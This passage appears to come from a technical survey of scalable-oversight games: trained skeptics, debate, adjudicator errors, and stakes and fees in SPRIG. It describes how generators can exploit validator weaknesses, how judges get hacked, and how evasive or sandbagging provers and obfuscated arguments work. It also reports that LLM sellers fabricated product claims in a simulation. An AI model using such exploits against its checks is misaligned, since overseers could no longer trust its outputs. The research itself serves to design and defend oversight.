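They also used the skeptic to guide solvers while they worked, and reported an average gain of 3.4 points over the best rival process reward model. That figure looks too high. For one of the four solvers, the averages they list imply a lead of 12.6 points, but the lead does not exceed 6.4 points on any single benchmark. Weighting the individual scores equally gives a gain of about 2.3 points.

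A skeptic trained this way learns about the errors that the generator plants. In this experiment, the skeptic still accepted steps that applied a theorem without checking its conditions, such as using the alternating series test on a series whose signs do not alternate from each term to the next. Juneja and colleagues suspect that their generator struggled to produce errors of this type. Even perfectly accurate labels can therefore leave the skeptic unprepared for the mistakes that real solvers make.

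### An external check of one objection

Most important claims have no ground-truth label. But many are true only if they meet every requirement on a long list, and someone can test any one of those requirements. A biography is accurate if each fact in it is correct, and a program is correct if it gives the right output for every input. Testing every requirement takes a lot of work for the biography and is impossible for the program, so the skeptic's job is to pick the one most worth testing.

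Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, turn this into a training method. Let R(c) be 1 if the answer meets requirement c and 0 if it violates it. The answer is fully correct if the product of R(c) over all requirements is 1. Since each factor is either 0 or 1, the product equals the smallest factor. A skeptic that always finds a violated requirement when there is one therefore gives the generator the same reward as testing every requirement. The training problem becomes

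max over generators, min over skeptics, of the expected value of R(c),

where c is the requirement that the skeptic names. One round goes as follows:

1. The generator writes several answers to the same task (ten biographies or eight programs).
2. The skeptic reads each answer and names a requirement that it probably violates. It gets four attempts per biography and two per program.
3. An external validator tests the requirements that the skeptic named and no others.
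4. Training makes the generator more likely to write answers like those that passed and less likely to write answers like those that failed.
5. Training makes the skeptic more likely to raise objections like those that exposed a real violation and less likely to raise objections like those that the validator rejected.

The last two steps use direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs.

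For a biography, the skeptic quotes a short fact and gives the number of the sentence it comes from. The validator first checks that the sentence states this fact, so the skeptic can't win by inventing claims and attributing them to the generator. It then checks the fact against Wikipedia. For a program, the skeptic writes a test input. The validator runs the generated program and a reference program on that input, and upholds the objection if the outputs differ or the generated program crashes.

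One biography shows how the skeptic improved. It said that Amina Wadud was the first woman to lead a Friday prayer in a major American mosque. Before training, the skeptic objected to the biography's description of her as a prominent Islamic scholar based in the United States. After training, it objected that the prayer took place in a church hall.

Wu and colleagues compared their method with FactTune-FS, which checks every fact in every biography. They measured accuracy by FactScore, the share of stated facts that Wikipedia supports. These are their results for eight-sentence biographies with an 8-billion-parameter model:

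| | FactScore | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Validator calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.653 | 22.5 | 12.0 | none |
| FactTune-FS | 0.867 | 25.1 | 3.8 | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 0.889 | 24.3 | 3.0 | 76,800 |

RLAC needed 5.7 times fewer calls. The reduction was smaller for four-sentence biographies, at 4.4 times, as one would expect if checking everything takes more calls for longer texts. A learned reward model that scored whole biographies without checking any facts reached only 0.723.

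The saving is more convincing than the lead in accuracy. The test covered 50 people. In three repeated runs with a smaller model, RLAC averaged 0.831 and FactTune-FS 0.793, each with a standard deviation of just under 0.02, so the lead is probably real on this measure. But the same Wikipedia check supplied both the training reward and the test score, so both would have gone up if the generator had learned to exploit a weakness in the check.

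On separate code benchmarks, RLAC raised the average score from 50.8 to 53.2 for one model and from 55.1 to 56.6 for another. The best competing method, which rewards programs for passing a fixed set of tests, reached 52.3 and 55.9. RLAC led by only a fraction of a point, but it trained on 2,000 problems, compared with about 22,000 for the other method, and ran 192,000 tests, compared with 7.86 million.

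#### Does the skeptic need training?

Wu and colleagues also trained generators against a skeptic that they left unchanged. On biographies with the smaller model, this generator had a slightly higher FactScore, 0.825 compared with 0.817, because it stated fewer facts, with 17.8 correct and 3.8 incorrect ones per biography instead of 21.6 and 4.8. Wu and colleagues call the higher score superficial, but a designer who cares only about avoiding errors might prefer the shorter list. The payoffs don't reward the generator for including more correct facts, so leaving facts out is an easy way to survive challenge.

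On code, the share of test cases that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds for the unchanged skeptic, but stayed above 39% for the trained one. The generator had apparently learned to pass the tests that the unchanged skeptic tended to write. Final scores on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, were 92.1% with the unchanged skeptic and 93.3% with the trained one, a difference of two problems. The fall in detection is better evidence for training the skeptic than the final scores.

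#### What the check misses

To see how the validator's errors enter the payoffs, let d be the chance that the skeptic names a real violation when the answer contains one. Let s be the chance that the validator confirms a real violation, and w the chance that it upholds a baseless objection. A true answer is then refuted with probability t = w and a false one with probability f = ds + (1 − d)w, so

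f − t = d(s − w).

The game works only if the skeptic finds errors and the validator rules on challenges better than chance. When Wu and colleagues replaced the validator's rulings with random ones, the FactScore fell to 0.607, slightly below the 0.619 of the model before training. They call this a "noisy validator", but fully random rulings make s equal to w, so we can infer little from this result about mild noise.

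Giving the skeptic more attempts increases wrongful refutations. If the validator upholds 2% of baseless objections and a true answer must survive four such objections, it fails 7.8% of the time, assuming the errors are independent. The skeptic may also learn which baseless objections succeed, in which case w is much higher than the validator's average error rate.

In the code experiments, the skeptic earns the same reward whether the mistake is in the generator's program or the reference program. A language model wrote the reference programs, and Wu and colleagues kept those that passed the dataset's own tests, with a pass rate of 99.7%. But the skeptic doesn't draw its inputs from those tests. It looks for unusual inputs, where the reference program is also more likely to be wrong. It can also win when a problem allows several correct outputs and the two programs give different ones. Using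 reference programs by a different model, GPT-4o, led to almost the same average score (56.5 instead of 56.6), which is somewhat reassuring.

The validator can't check some other properties at all. Checking a biography's stated facts can't show that it omits the most important event in the person's life, or that it arranges true facts to give a false impression. Comparing outputs doesn't show whether a program is readable or secure. A formal proof checker makes the fewest errors of any external check, but the argument must be written in a formal language, and designs that include a proof checker often use it only as a last resort. For a question such as whether a policy is wise, there may be no single requirement that anyone can test, so somebody has to weigh the arguments.

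### A judge who reads the arguments

In Kovařík and Carey's model, debate can go wrong even when the judge reasons perfectly about everything it hears. Both debaters know the true state of the world and choose their answers at the same time. After they argue, the judge performs one experiment to learn about the world and divides the reward between them. The answer of the debater with the higher payoff becomes the outcome, and a function τ measures its distance from the truth.

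Under the strict definition, a debate is ε-truth-promoting if the error τ is at most ε in every possible world, for every equilibrium and every dialogue that can occur in it. A weaker version requires only that the average error be at most ε. The strict definition is demanding because a single world where τ exceeds ε violates it.

Most of their results concern the simple game from the previous section, which they call a feature debate. The answer is a number from 0 to 1. If the debaters answer x and y and the judge's final estimate is m, the first debater receives

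|m − y| − |m − x|

and the second receives the opposite. Each debater therefore wants the judge to end up closer to its own answer. The judge can verify any one feature, so a false statement about a feature doesn't pay: the opponent would point it out, and the judge would check it and penalise the liar. As a result, the debaters in this model say only true things, and every failure comes from which truths they select.

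#### Stalling

Suppose the question is whether a patient can safely take a drug. The answer is yes if two ordinary test results are both normal and the patient has no harmful complication. Each test result has a 50% chance of being normal. Two complications are possible, each so rare that the judge ignores it until somebody mentions it. Each is harmless if the patient also has a gene variant that protects against it, and each variant is just as rare. This patient has normal test results, both complications and both protective variants, so the true answer is yes (1). Each debater can reveal two facts.

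Without the complications, the truthful debater would reveal both test results and win. But the opponent, who has answered 0, opens by revealing the first complication. The judge's estimate drops from 1/4 to almost 0, and the truthful debater has to reveal the first gene variant to bring it back to 1/4. The opponent then reveals the second complication, and the truthful debater uses its last turn to reveal the second variant. The judge never hears the test results, so the estimate ends at 1/4 and the truthful debater's payoff is 1/4 − 3/4 = −1/2.

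Speaking first doesn't help, because the truthful debater still needs both of its turns for the gene variants. Both debaters therefore do best by answering 1/4 from the start. Kovařík and Carey's test of swapping the speakers wouldn't detect this failure, because the error is 3/4 in either order.

#### Confusing the judge

A debater can also gain by keeping the judge's opinion unstable. Suppose ten switches each have a 0.1% chance of being on, and the question is whether an odd number are on. The judge starts out about 99% sure of no. If all ten are actually on, the first switch a debater reveals makes the judge about 99% sure of yes, the next about 99% sure of no, and so on. As long as some switches remain hidden, the last speaker can get whichever verdict it wants by either revealing another switch or mentioning something irrelevant. Swapping the speaking order would reveal this problem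 immediately.

#### Who has to prove what

Some of these failures depend on the rules of the debate as much as on the judge. In the previous section's example, all ten conditions held, but the debater for "yes" had time to reveal only five. In a generator–skeptic game, the generator would claim that all ten hold, and the skeptic would have to name one that fails. None does, so the claim would survive even though the judge can check only one condition.

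The same change helps with the drug. If the skeptic may raise only one objection and the generator may answer it, the skeptic can mention one complication, the generator replies with the gene variant, and the claim survives. If a test result had been abnormal, the skeptic would have named it and the generator would have had no reply. The advantage disappears if refuting a false claim takes many facts together, because the skeptic then has too few turns to present them.

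#### Independent evidence

Kovařík and Carey get more favourable results when the arguments are separate pieces of evidence about a yes-or-no question. They assume that, once the answer is fixed, the pieces are statistically independent. The judge can then add them up on a logarithmic scale. If p is the logarithm of the starting odds, the final log-odds are

p + (evidence presented for yes) − (evidence presented for no).

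Each debater presents its strongest evidence, the speaking order doesn't matter, and there is exactly one optimal answer. That answer can still be badly wrong. Suppose the judge starts at even odds. Two pieces of evidence favour yes, and each multiplies the odds of yes by eight. Ten favour no, and each halves those odds. All the evidence together gives odds of 16 to 1 against yes, a probability of about 6%. With two arguments per side, however, the judge hears both pieces for yes but only two of the ten for no, and ends at 16 to 1 in favour of yes, or about 94%. The judge leans towards the right answer only if each side is allowed at least seven arguments.

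The error on this scale is the difference between the amounts of evidence the two sides left unused. Here yes left none and no left eight doublings, so the error is eight doublings. The last argument for no was as strong as the first, which was a warning sign. If debaters present their best evidence first, nothing they leave out can be stronger than their last argument. A judge who knows roughly how many arguments remain can use this to bound how far the verdict might move. The judge can also stop early once the losing side's remaining turns could no longer change the result.

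#### Limited bandwidth

In another variant, an argument is too short to describe a feature fully and reveals only one binary digit of its value. The debate can still come close to the truth if some features matter much less than others. Kovařík and Carey assume that the first feature can change the answer by at most L/2, the second by at most L/4, the third by at most L/8, and so on. With N arguments per side, the debate is then truth-promoting to within

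L/2^⌊√N⌋,

where ⌊√N⌋ is the square root of N rounded down. Nine arguments per side guarantee an error of at most L/8, and a hundred guarantee less than a thousandth of L. The square root appears because revealing the first k digits of the first k features takes k² arguments. The result suggests giving judges questions where many details refine the answer but few can overturn it. A question such as whether all of a long list of conditions hold is the opposite, because any one of them can reverse the answer.

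All of these judges start with the correct probabilities and update them without mistakes. Kovařík and Carey suggest modelling a biased judge as one with the wrong starting probabilities, but leave the analysis to future work. If the evidence is independent, a judge whose starting odds of yes are eight times too low gives the wrong verdict only when the evidence it hears favours yes by less than a factor of eight. A judge who overrates a certain type of evidence, such as vivid anecdotes, is more dangerous, because the debaters can look for anecdotes to present.

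### Harmless noise and exploitable errors

Suppose an adjudicator reverses its ruling at random with probability η, whatever the claim and whatever the arguments. The share of false claims refuted becomes f(1 − η) + (1 − f)η, and the same formula applies to t. The gap between them becomes

(1 − 2η)(f − t).

If false claims are refuted more often than true ones, they still will be when each ruling is reversed at random with probability η, as long as η is below one half. Reversing 20% of rulings shrinks the gap between the two refutation rates by 40%, but a generator that has to answer still has the same best answer. If honest work takes effort, the designer can make up for the smaller gap with larger payoffs.

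If the generator can stay silent, even this noise makes it withhold some claims it would otherwise make. With the payoffs used earlier, a gain of 1 and a loss of 3, and refutation rates of 60% for false claims and 10% for true ones, the generator spoke when it was more than 70% confident. If the adjudicator reverses one ruling in ten, the rates become 58% and 18%, and the generator needs more than 82.5% confidence.

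The calculation fails once a player can influence the chance of an error. A check that gives the wrong result on one test input in a thousand does little harm if the inputs are random, but a skeptic that can find such an input for each program can get every correct program refuted. The generator can likewise choose claims on topics where the judge rarely notices mistakes. Even random errors become exploitable if a player can keep trying. With a 2% error rate, a skeptic that raises a hundred baseless objections gets at least one upheld 87% of the time.

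A designer can treat an adjudicator's errors as harmless noise if they occur in fewer than half of rulings and their probability doesn't depend on what the players claim, argue or repeat. Training may teach the players to exploit any other error. Researchers call this judge hacking when the adjudicator is a judge.

To tell which kind of error a game has, the designer can have a more reliable adjudicator recheck a sample of rulings and count errors on true and false claims separately. The sample should include rounds from both trained and untrained players on the same tasks. If the error rates are similar for both groups, averaging several votes will reduce the noise, as Kenton and colleagues do with eight votes from their judge. If trained players cause more errors, extra votes from the same judge won't help much, because it will tend to make the same mistake each time. The designer then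 has to restrict which objections are allowed, repair the check or find another adjudicator.

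## Setting stakes for claims and fees for challenges

Charging a fee F for each failed challenge, as in the inspection game, is the usual defence against a skeptic that keeps objecting until the adjudicator makes a mistake. If a challenge succeeds, the skeptic receives the generator's stake S.

Without a fee, the skeptic should object to everything. Suppose the adjudicator upholds a share w of baseless objections. Each one earns the skeptic wS on average and costs it nothing, so even a 2% error rate rewards an endless stream of them. Baseless objections lose money only if

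F > wS/(1 − w).

With a stake S of 20, the fee F must exceed 0.41 to deter baseless objections if the adjudicator upholds 2% of them, and 5 if it upholds 20%. But a high fee also deters skeptics who are right. If the adjudicator upholds a share s of sound objections, a skeptic that has found a real flaw will raise it only if F is below sS/(1 − s), which is 30 when s is 60%. Some fee satisfies both conditions whenever s is larger than w, the share of baseless objections upheld.

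Often the skeptic only suspects a flaw. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (2026), a design for settling compensation claims over damage by AI agents, calculates how strong the suspicion must be. If inspecting a claim costs k and the adjudicator always rules correctly, a challenge pays when the chance that the claim is false exceeds

(F + k)/(S + F).

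This is also the equilibrium share of false claims in the inspection game. With a stake of 100 and an inspection cost of 2, the skeptic must be 51% sure that a claim is false before challenging it if the fee equals the stake, 11% sure if the fee is 10, and 2% sure if challenges are free. A fee as large as the stake protects any false claim that looks even slightly more likely to be true than false. According to the same design, low fees invite griefing (challenges filed to harass), and operators must tune the ratio themselves.

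*Evidence Markets* (2026) has a language model rule first and then lets traders bid stakes for the right to dispute the ruling, so challengers set the price of a dispute. It argues that a trader with no evidence of an error has nothing to gain from a dispute, but this holds only if nobody can persuade the final adjudicator to rule wrongly. A fee also doesn't stop a skeptic from causing the failure it reports. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes insurance that pays users when an AI agent breaks a promise and requires a bond from anyone who files a claim, but a user can still trick the agent into breaking its promise and then collect.

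### How SPRIG moves the money

Carré, Gabriel and colleagues, in *Smart Proofs via Recursive Information Gathering*, give the most fully worked scheme of stakes and fees. Their protocol, SPRIG, dates from 2021 and checks mathematical proofs. Mathematicians rarely write out every logical step, because a proof that a computer could check would be far too long. SPRIG lets the generator post a sketch and expand only the steps that somebody doubts. For example, the generator might post this sketch:

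1. For every N from 2 upwards, N! + 1 is not divisible by any number from 2 to N.
2. So for every N there is a prime larger than N.
3. So there are infinitely many primes.

The generator locks a stake when submitting the sketch. For a fixed time, anyone may question a step by locking a fee, called a bounty in SPRIG. Suppose a skeptic questions line 2. The generator, or anyone else who understands the argument, has a fixed time to expand it, for instance by adding that every prime factor of N! + 1 must be larger than N. The expansion also carries a stake, and skeptics can question its steps. After a set number of levels, only a machine-checkable proof counts as an answer, and a proof checker decides whether it is valid.

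The money then moves as follows:

- If the sketch survives, the generator gets its stake back.
- If somebody answers a question successfully, the first to do so receives the skeptic's fee.
- If nobody answers in time, the sketch is refuted. The first skeptic with an unanswered question gets its fee back and takes the stake. Later skeptics with unanswered questions only get their fees back.
- If an expansion is itself refuted, one part of its stake goes to the skeptic who asked for it and the other to the skeptic who refuted it.

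The protocol destroys the small charge for running the proof checker. All other payments go from one player to another, so they are zero-sum. The game as a whole is not zero-sum, because the generator also benefits from acceptance in other ways, such as credit for the theorem, and the skeptic loses nothing from this even when the proof is invalid.

A refuted sketch may still be sound if its author was too slow to fill in a step before the deadline.

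### A model with two levels

Carré and colleagues analyse a simplified game with one generator, one skeptic and at most two questions. The generator knows the chance P that its sketch is valid, meaning that it can be expanded all the way down. The skeptic knows only that P is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. When the skeptic asks a question, the generator finds out whether its proof is valid. It can then concede or reply, and replying when the proof is invalid counts as a bluff.

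In the baseline example, acceptance is worth 10 to the generator if nobody questioned the sketch (B₂ = 10) and 40 if it survived a question (B₁ = B₀ = 40). The fees and the stake on the reply are each 5. The opening stake S varies.

| How the game ends | Generator | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| Generator posts nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Skeptic asks nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Generator concedes after one question | −S | S |
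| Generator replies, skeptic stops | 45 | −5 |
| Second question, proof checker accepts | 50 | −10 |
| Second question, no valid proof | −S − 5 | S + 5 |

The game has exactly one perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each player does the best it can given its beliefs, and those beliefs follow from the other player's strategy by Bayes' rule. The generator posts a sketch if P is above some threshold. Depending on the stakes and fees, the skeptic questions every sketch (type 1), some at random (type 2) or none (type 3). In a type 3 equilibrium, the generator posts everything and half of all accepted sketches are invalid, so acceptance is no evidence that a sketch is valid.

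#### A stake of 20

The calculation starts from the last move. A skeptic that has paid for one question and received a reply ends at −5 if it stops. If it asks again, it ends at −10 when the proof is valid and +25 when it isn't. It is indifferent between stopping and asking again if six replies in seven come from valid proofs, so exactly one reply in seven must be a bluff. If bluffs were more common, the skeptic would always ask again, and bluffing would no longer be profitable.

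A generator with an invalid proof loses 20 by conceding. If it bluffs, it gains 45 when the skeptic stops and loses 25 when the skeptic asks again, so it is indifferent between bluffing and conceding if the skeptic asks again 13 times out of 14. At that rate, the generator expects to gain about 49.6 from posting a valid proof and lose 20 from posting an invalid one, so it posts whenever it is more than 29% confident that its proof is valid.

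Of every 100 sketches posted, 64.4 are valid. For six replies in seven to be valid, the generator must bluff on 10.7 of the 35.6 invalid ones. One bluff in 14 gets through, so the protocol accepts 0.8 invalid sketches along with the 64.4 valid ones, and 98.8% of accepted sketches are valid. The generator concedes the other 24.9 and pays the skeptic 498 in total. The 75.1 replies cost the skeptic an average of 5 each, or 375 in total. The skeptic therefore profits from questioning every sketch, so the equilibrium is type 1.

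#### A stake of 10

If the skeptic questioned every sketch at this stake, it would lose about 0.95 per sketch, because concessions now pay only half as much. So it leaves some unquestioned, which encourages less confident generators to post, until the sketches are bad enough for questioning to break even. The generator ends up posting at any confidence above 7%, 53% of posted sketches are valid, and the skeptic questions 62% of them. Out of 100 posted sketches, the protocol accepts 53.3 valid ones and 18.2 invalid ones, nearly all of which get through because the skeptic didn't question them. Only 75% of accepted sketches are therefore valid.

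The same calculation for other stakes gives these results:

| Opening stake | Sketches questioned | Accepted sketches that are valid | Valid sketches never posted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0% | 50.0% | 0% |
| 10 | 62% | 74.5% | 0.4% |
| 12 | 78% | 85.2% | 2.3% |
| 15 | 100% | 98.5% | 5.4% |
| 20 | 100% | 98.8% | 8.2% |
| 40 | 100% | 99.4% | 19.9% |
| 100 | 100% | 99.8% | 44.5% |

The skeptic never asks anything if the stake is below about 8.7, and it questions every sketch if the stake is above about 14. These figures correct an error in the 2021 appendix, where the formula for the skeptic's profit leaves out what the skeptic wins from bluffers at the second question. With the printed formula, the skeptic would question every sketch only at stakes above about 33.

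### What high stakes cost

The last column of the table shows the drawback of a high stake. With 100 at risk, a generator posts only if it is at least 67% confident, and 45% of valid proofs are never posted. The share of accepted sketches that are valid is one percentage point higher than with a stake of 20. Carré and colleagues recommend the lowest stake at which the skeptic still questions everything. They would rather a designer err by rejecting valid proofs than by accepting invalid ones, because other people build on accepted results, while a rejected author can rewrite the proof and try again.

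Discouraging unsure generators doesn't even make accepted claims more reliable once every sketch is questioned. In the baseline example, the number of invalid sketches accepted for each valid one is then

5/(S + 10) × 5/(S + 50).

The first factor is the number of bluffs per valid reply, and the second is the chance that a bluff gets through. Neither factor includes the generator's threshold for posting. A higher stake helps by making second questions more rewarding and bluffs more costly.

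This is encouraging for games in which the generator has to answer, like Alice in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues. If the generator in this model had to post every sketch, more of the posted sketches would be bad, so the skeptic would profit more from questioning them. A stake of 9 would then be enough to make the skeptic question every sketch, 98% of accepted sketches would be valid, and no valid proof would be held back.

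For voluntary claims, Carré and colleagues suggest a stake that starts low and rises over time. An author with a silly notation mistake would then lose little, because skeptics would compete to point it out first. This requires several skeptics, because a single skeptic, as in most AI training games, would do better to wait until the stake had grown to point out the mistake.

The model also contradicts their expectation that proofs will rarely reach the machine-checked level, since the losing side should give up earlier. At a stake of 20, the skeptic questions every sketch, 75% of generators reply, and 13 of 14 replies draw a second question. About 70% of posted sketches therefore end with a proof checker or with the generator's failure to produce a checkable proof. This is a serious drawback if such proofs take a lot of work to write, and the model leaves that work out.

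### What an unchallenged claim tells an observer

At a stake of 10, an accepted sketch has a 53% chance of being valid if nobody questioned it, and a 98% chance if the protocol accepted it after a question. An observer who sees only "accepted" can't tell whether anyone questioned the sketch.

The skeptic's silence carries no information in this model, because the skeptic knows nothing about the particular sketch and chooses at random. The slight rise from 50% to 53% comes entirely from the generator's decision to post. Silence becomes informative if skeptics read the claim first. Let c be the chance that the claim is true before anyone has had the opportunity to object, and let g be the chance that somebody would have objected if it were false. If nobody challenges true claims, an unchallenged claim is true with probability

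c/(c + (1 − c)(1 − g)).

Suppose a claim's chance of being true, c, is 50%. If nobody challenges it, that chance rises to 53% when the probability that a false claim draws an objection, g, is 10%, and to 91% when g is 90%. Even when a flaw is obvious to anyone who looks, g can be low, because somebody has to read the claim, notice the flaw and decide that objecting is worth the fee.

Barbosa, Kirshner and colleagues (2025), in *A New Incentive Model For Content Trust*, face this problem with news and social media. Authors may put up a "veracity bond" on a factual claim. A challenger must match it, and a jury decides who loses. If nobody challenges the claim in time, the author gets the bond back. Barbosa and colleagues point out that an unchallenged claim might be obviously true, too trivial to challenge, or unread by anyone able to judge it. They leave open how a platform should tell these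 cases apart.

Their matched bonds make the problem worse. A losing challenger forfeits the whole bond, but a winning challenger receives only part of the author's bond, because the jurors and the platform take a share. If the winner's part is 60%, a challenger expects to profit only if they are more than 62.5% sure of winning. A claim could therefore go unchallenged even if every reader thinks it is probably false. The scheme would also show content with larger bonds to more people, which might attract challengers but would make unchecked claims look more credible.

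A true claim that survives one challenge can still be refuted later, because the next challenger in the queue can take it to another jury. If each jury independently has a 10% chance of wrongly upholding a challenge, a true claim that faces five challengers has a 41% chance of being refuted.

Barbosa and colleagues calculated that if 10% of potential jurors are willing to collude on their votes, the chance that they form a majority on a jury of 21 is below 0.2%. The calculation does not cover jurors who are honestly mistaken, and Barbosa and colleagues did not test whether bonds make authors more truthful.

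With random audits, the observer knows a minimum value for g. *TAO* (2025), a system for checking whether a provider ran a neural network correctly, combines voluntary challenges with random audits. If 5% of results are challenged or audited and the check misses one fraud in a thousand, a dishonest provider is caught 4.995% of the time. The stake must then be about twenty times the gain from cheating to deter it. An audited sample also lets the designer estimate how many unchallenged claims are false.

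### Attacks on the stakes and fees

Carré and colleagues list six ways to abuse SPRIG.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Proposed defence |
|---|---|---|
| Carpet-bomber | A skeptic questions every step in the hope that the generator runs out of time | Fees that are not too small relative to the stake; more time to answer |
| Nitpicker | A skeptic demands detail down to the last level, perhaps to delay a rival's result | Sufficient fees; deadlines that allow for a full expansion; steps of similar difficulty |
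| Evasive prover | A generator hides one step as hard as the whole theorem among harmless steps that look difficult | High stakes; more time for questions; limits on length and number of levels |
| Sandbagger | A generator answers one question with many separate proofs, so that skeptics can't check them all | Stakes that are not too small relative to the fee; more time for questions |
| Misleader | A generator adds doubtful steps and questions them itself, to intimidate other skeptics or make them think somebody is already on the case | The same as for the sandbagger |
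| Plagiarist | Somebody who can't do the mathematics copies another generator's answers | The original author puts the same questions to the copier and answers them first |

The 2021 paper argues informally for these defences and says the protocol will probably be robust. It proves no bound on any of the attacks, and the two-level model can't test most of them, since its only skeptic can ask one question at a time.

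A simple calculation shows that two of the defences pull against each other. Suppose a sketch has n steps. A carpet-bomber questions all of them, and the generator has time to answer only m. The attacker pays m fees and wins the stake, so the attack makes a profit unless S/F is at most m. Now suppose an evasive prover hides one bad step among n steps that look equally suspicious. A skeptic who questions them all loses n − 1 fees and wins the stake, so it breaks even only if S/F is at least n − 1. The ratio of stake to fee can meet both conditions only if

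n − 1 ≤ S/F ≤ m.

With a stake of 20 and a fee of 5, skeptics can afford to search sketches of up to five steps, and the generator needs time to answer at least four questions. Raising the stake to 100 lets skeptics search longer sketches, but makes carpet-bombing profitable against a generator that can answer fewer than 20 questions in time. If a sketch has many more steps than its author can defend, no ratio of stake to fee works, and the designer has to limit its length or extend the deadline. The calculation also depends on the skeptic recognising the bad step once the generator expands it. A generator can also hide a flaw in sub-claims that nobody can resolve with reasonable effort, and no choice of stake and fee fixes that.

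The sandbagger gains more than comparing the stake with the fee suggests. With an opening stake of 20, a successful bogus answer to a question about its own sketch earns the generator 45 and saves the 20 it would lose by conceding, while a failed one loses only the 5 staked on the answer. A bogus answer is therefore worthwhile if it has more than about a 7% chance of succeeding, and only one of many attempts has to succeed to answer the question. The stake on each answer has to be large relative to everything the generator could gain, including the outside benefit of acceptance.

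Higher fees do not directly deter the misleader, because a generator that questions its own step and then answers it pays the fee to itself. Destroying part of every fee would make these self-challenges expensive, for the same reason Mamageishvili and Felten give for destroying part of a stake. It would not discourage honest skeptics any further, since they lose the whole fee either way.

A nitpicker may not care about the money. In the model, the skeptic has no outside interests, but a rival who gains 50 from a delay will pay two fees of 5 to cause it. The defence against plagiarism works only if the original author questions the copier promptly, so authors have to keep watching for copies. Carré and colleagues also suggest that authors commit to an encrypted version of each proof before revealing it, so that nobody can copy it as it is being published.

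### Penalties based on free complaints

Many people who notice false claims would never pay to challenge one. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a simulated marketplace where language models write product listings and buyers can complain for free. Buyers prefer products with more attractive features, so the models have a reason to invent some. Even when the models were told to be honest, fabrication rates under competitive pressure were between 63% and 80%.

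Nobody rules on individual complaints. The platform sees only the complaint rate D and lowers the seller's reputation r, a number from 0 to 1, by

c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ).

The threshold τ replaces the challenge fee. Some satisfied buyers complain by mistake, so the platform ignores complaints up to a level slightly above that background rate, and honest sellers lose almost nothing. In the experiments τ was about 0.075. The constant c sets the overall severity of penalties. The factor 1 + λr makes them harsher for sellers with a good reputation, because buyers scrutinise those sellers less. With λ at about 3.6, Yang and colleagues assume that a misled buyer is 4.6 times as likely to complain about a seller with no reputation as about a top-rated one. The platform can't estimate that ratio from complaints, because it never learns who was misled.

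Ignoring some complaints lets a seller who lies rarely enough avoid any penalty. Yang and colleagues report that their design is robust to sellers who try to exploit this.

They measured the harm from each policy as the share of buyers who chose a product because of false claims plus the share of sales that honest sellers lost through mistaken complaints. Their rule caused the least harm of the policies compared, with all four language models. Because the simulation sets the complaint rates, this result is evidence about the formula more than about real marketplaces.

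The penalty protected buyers partly by steering them away from low-rated sellers. The models lied much less only when the simulation also inserted a short note after a seller's rating fell, prompting it to reconsider what might have lost it sales. Yang and colleagues compared this note with a placebo note given at the same times and found that the reminder alone did not explain the change. Stating the reputation rule in the prompt did not lead to the same self-correction. A penalty can make honesty the better strategy, but a model may not become more honest unless training or a prompt connects its lies to the penalty.

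### Staked claims among language-model agents

AITRAP, a platform launched in October 2026, has 22 places for agents, each running a different language model. The agents earn credits by extending a shared network of reasoning steps. They can also register claims about the platform, and other agents can challenge those claims by putting up a stake. Lei and Lei (2026) followed one such claim from start to finish in *How a Prediction Dies*.

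The claim concerned links between different problem areas. Five of the first nine links came from a single line of work, and the claimant predicted that this line would keep its majority. Nobody could check the first version, because the claimant had not defined what counted as a link, what belonged to the line, or which data would settle the claim. In response to three challenges, the claimant went through four versions. The last version set a threshold of 50%, to be applied to the first snapshot with at least 20 links, and required any counting program to reproduce the nine original cases first.

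The first program compared a shortened identifier with full ones, so it found no matches and reported 0 out of 79. The required check on the nine known cases exposed the bug. The corrected count was 9 out of 79, or 11.4%, and the author declared the claim refuted and gave up the stake on it.

The challenges here turned a vague claim into one that could fail. The SPRIG model leaves this step out because its claims are precise from the start. But this is a single claim on a single platform, and the platform's creator is the study's first author. It doesn't show that staked claims are true more often than others. Nobody challenged the refutation in the next 24 hours, but that may mean only that nobody recounted. The software also had no way to mark a claim as refuted, so the author posted the result as an ordinary entry.

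*Mechanism-Implementation Divergence in a Deployed LLM Agent Economy* (Lei and Lei, 2026), another study of the platform, compared the announced rewards with what the code paid. One bonus was announced as ten times the basic reward of 20 credits, but the code paid 180 credits and imposed unannounced conditions, one of which required another agent to build on the follow-up to the rewarded step. Of 354 candidate steps, 301 failed this condition and none of them received the bonus, while 36 of the other 53 did. An agent that planned around the announced rule would have misjudged which steps earned the bonus. An equilibrium calculated from a table of stakes and fees is equally unreliable if the code pays something else, so the designer should check a sample of actual payments against the table before training begins.

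## Dealing with flaws that are too costly to find

Stakes and fees pay a skeptic for pointing out a flaw. They don't help a skeptic that knows a claim is false but can't tell which step of the argument is wrong. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that dishonest debaters could often put their opponents in this position, and named this the obfuscated arguments problem.

### Human debates about physics

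Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics problems, including ones about icebergs and a ball on a string. The judges had passed a test of critical reasoning but had got at least one much easier physics problem wrong, so they were unlikely to work out the answers alone. Each debater made several claims and could object to the other's, and the next round dealt with one disputed claim. Debaters could also ask an opponent's teammate what an earlier statement meant. The teammate had seen the debate only up to that statement, which made it harder for the opponent to change the statement's meaning later.

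These rules dealt with evasion and vague wording. But a debater could still defend a wrong answer by breaking it down into many plausible sub-claims, with a fatal error that neither side could locate. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, such an argument existed for every physics problem they studied.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that no known method can factor in a reasonable time. A quick test shows that it has prime factors smaller than itself. A dishonest generator denies this and picks a number X somewhere in the middle of the possible range:

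1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X.

The skeptic knows that at least one line is false, but to tell which, it would need to know roughly where a factor lies. If it could keep answering such questions, it could factor the number.

Letting the skeptic win by saying "there is a mistake somewhere" doesn't work, because a dishonest skeptic can say this about any long, correct argument. The judge can't easily tell whether the objection is honest, since nearly every step it checks will be correct even in a flawed argument.

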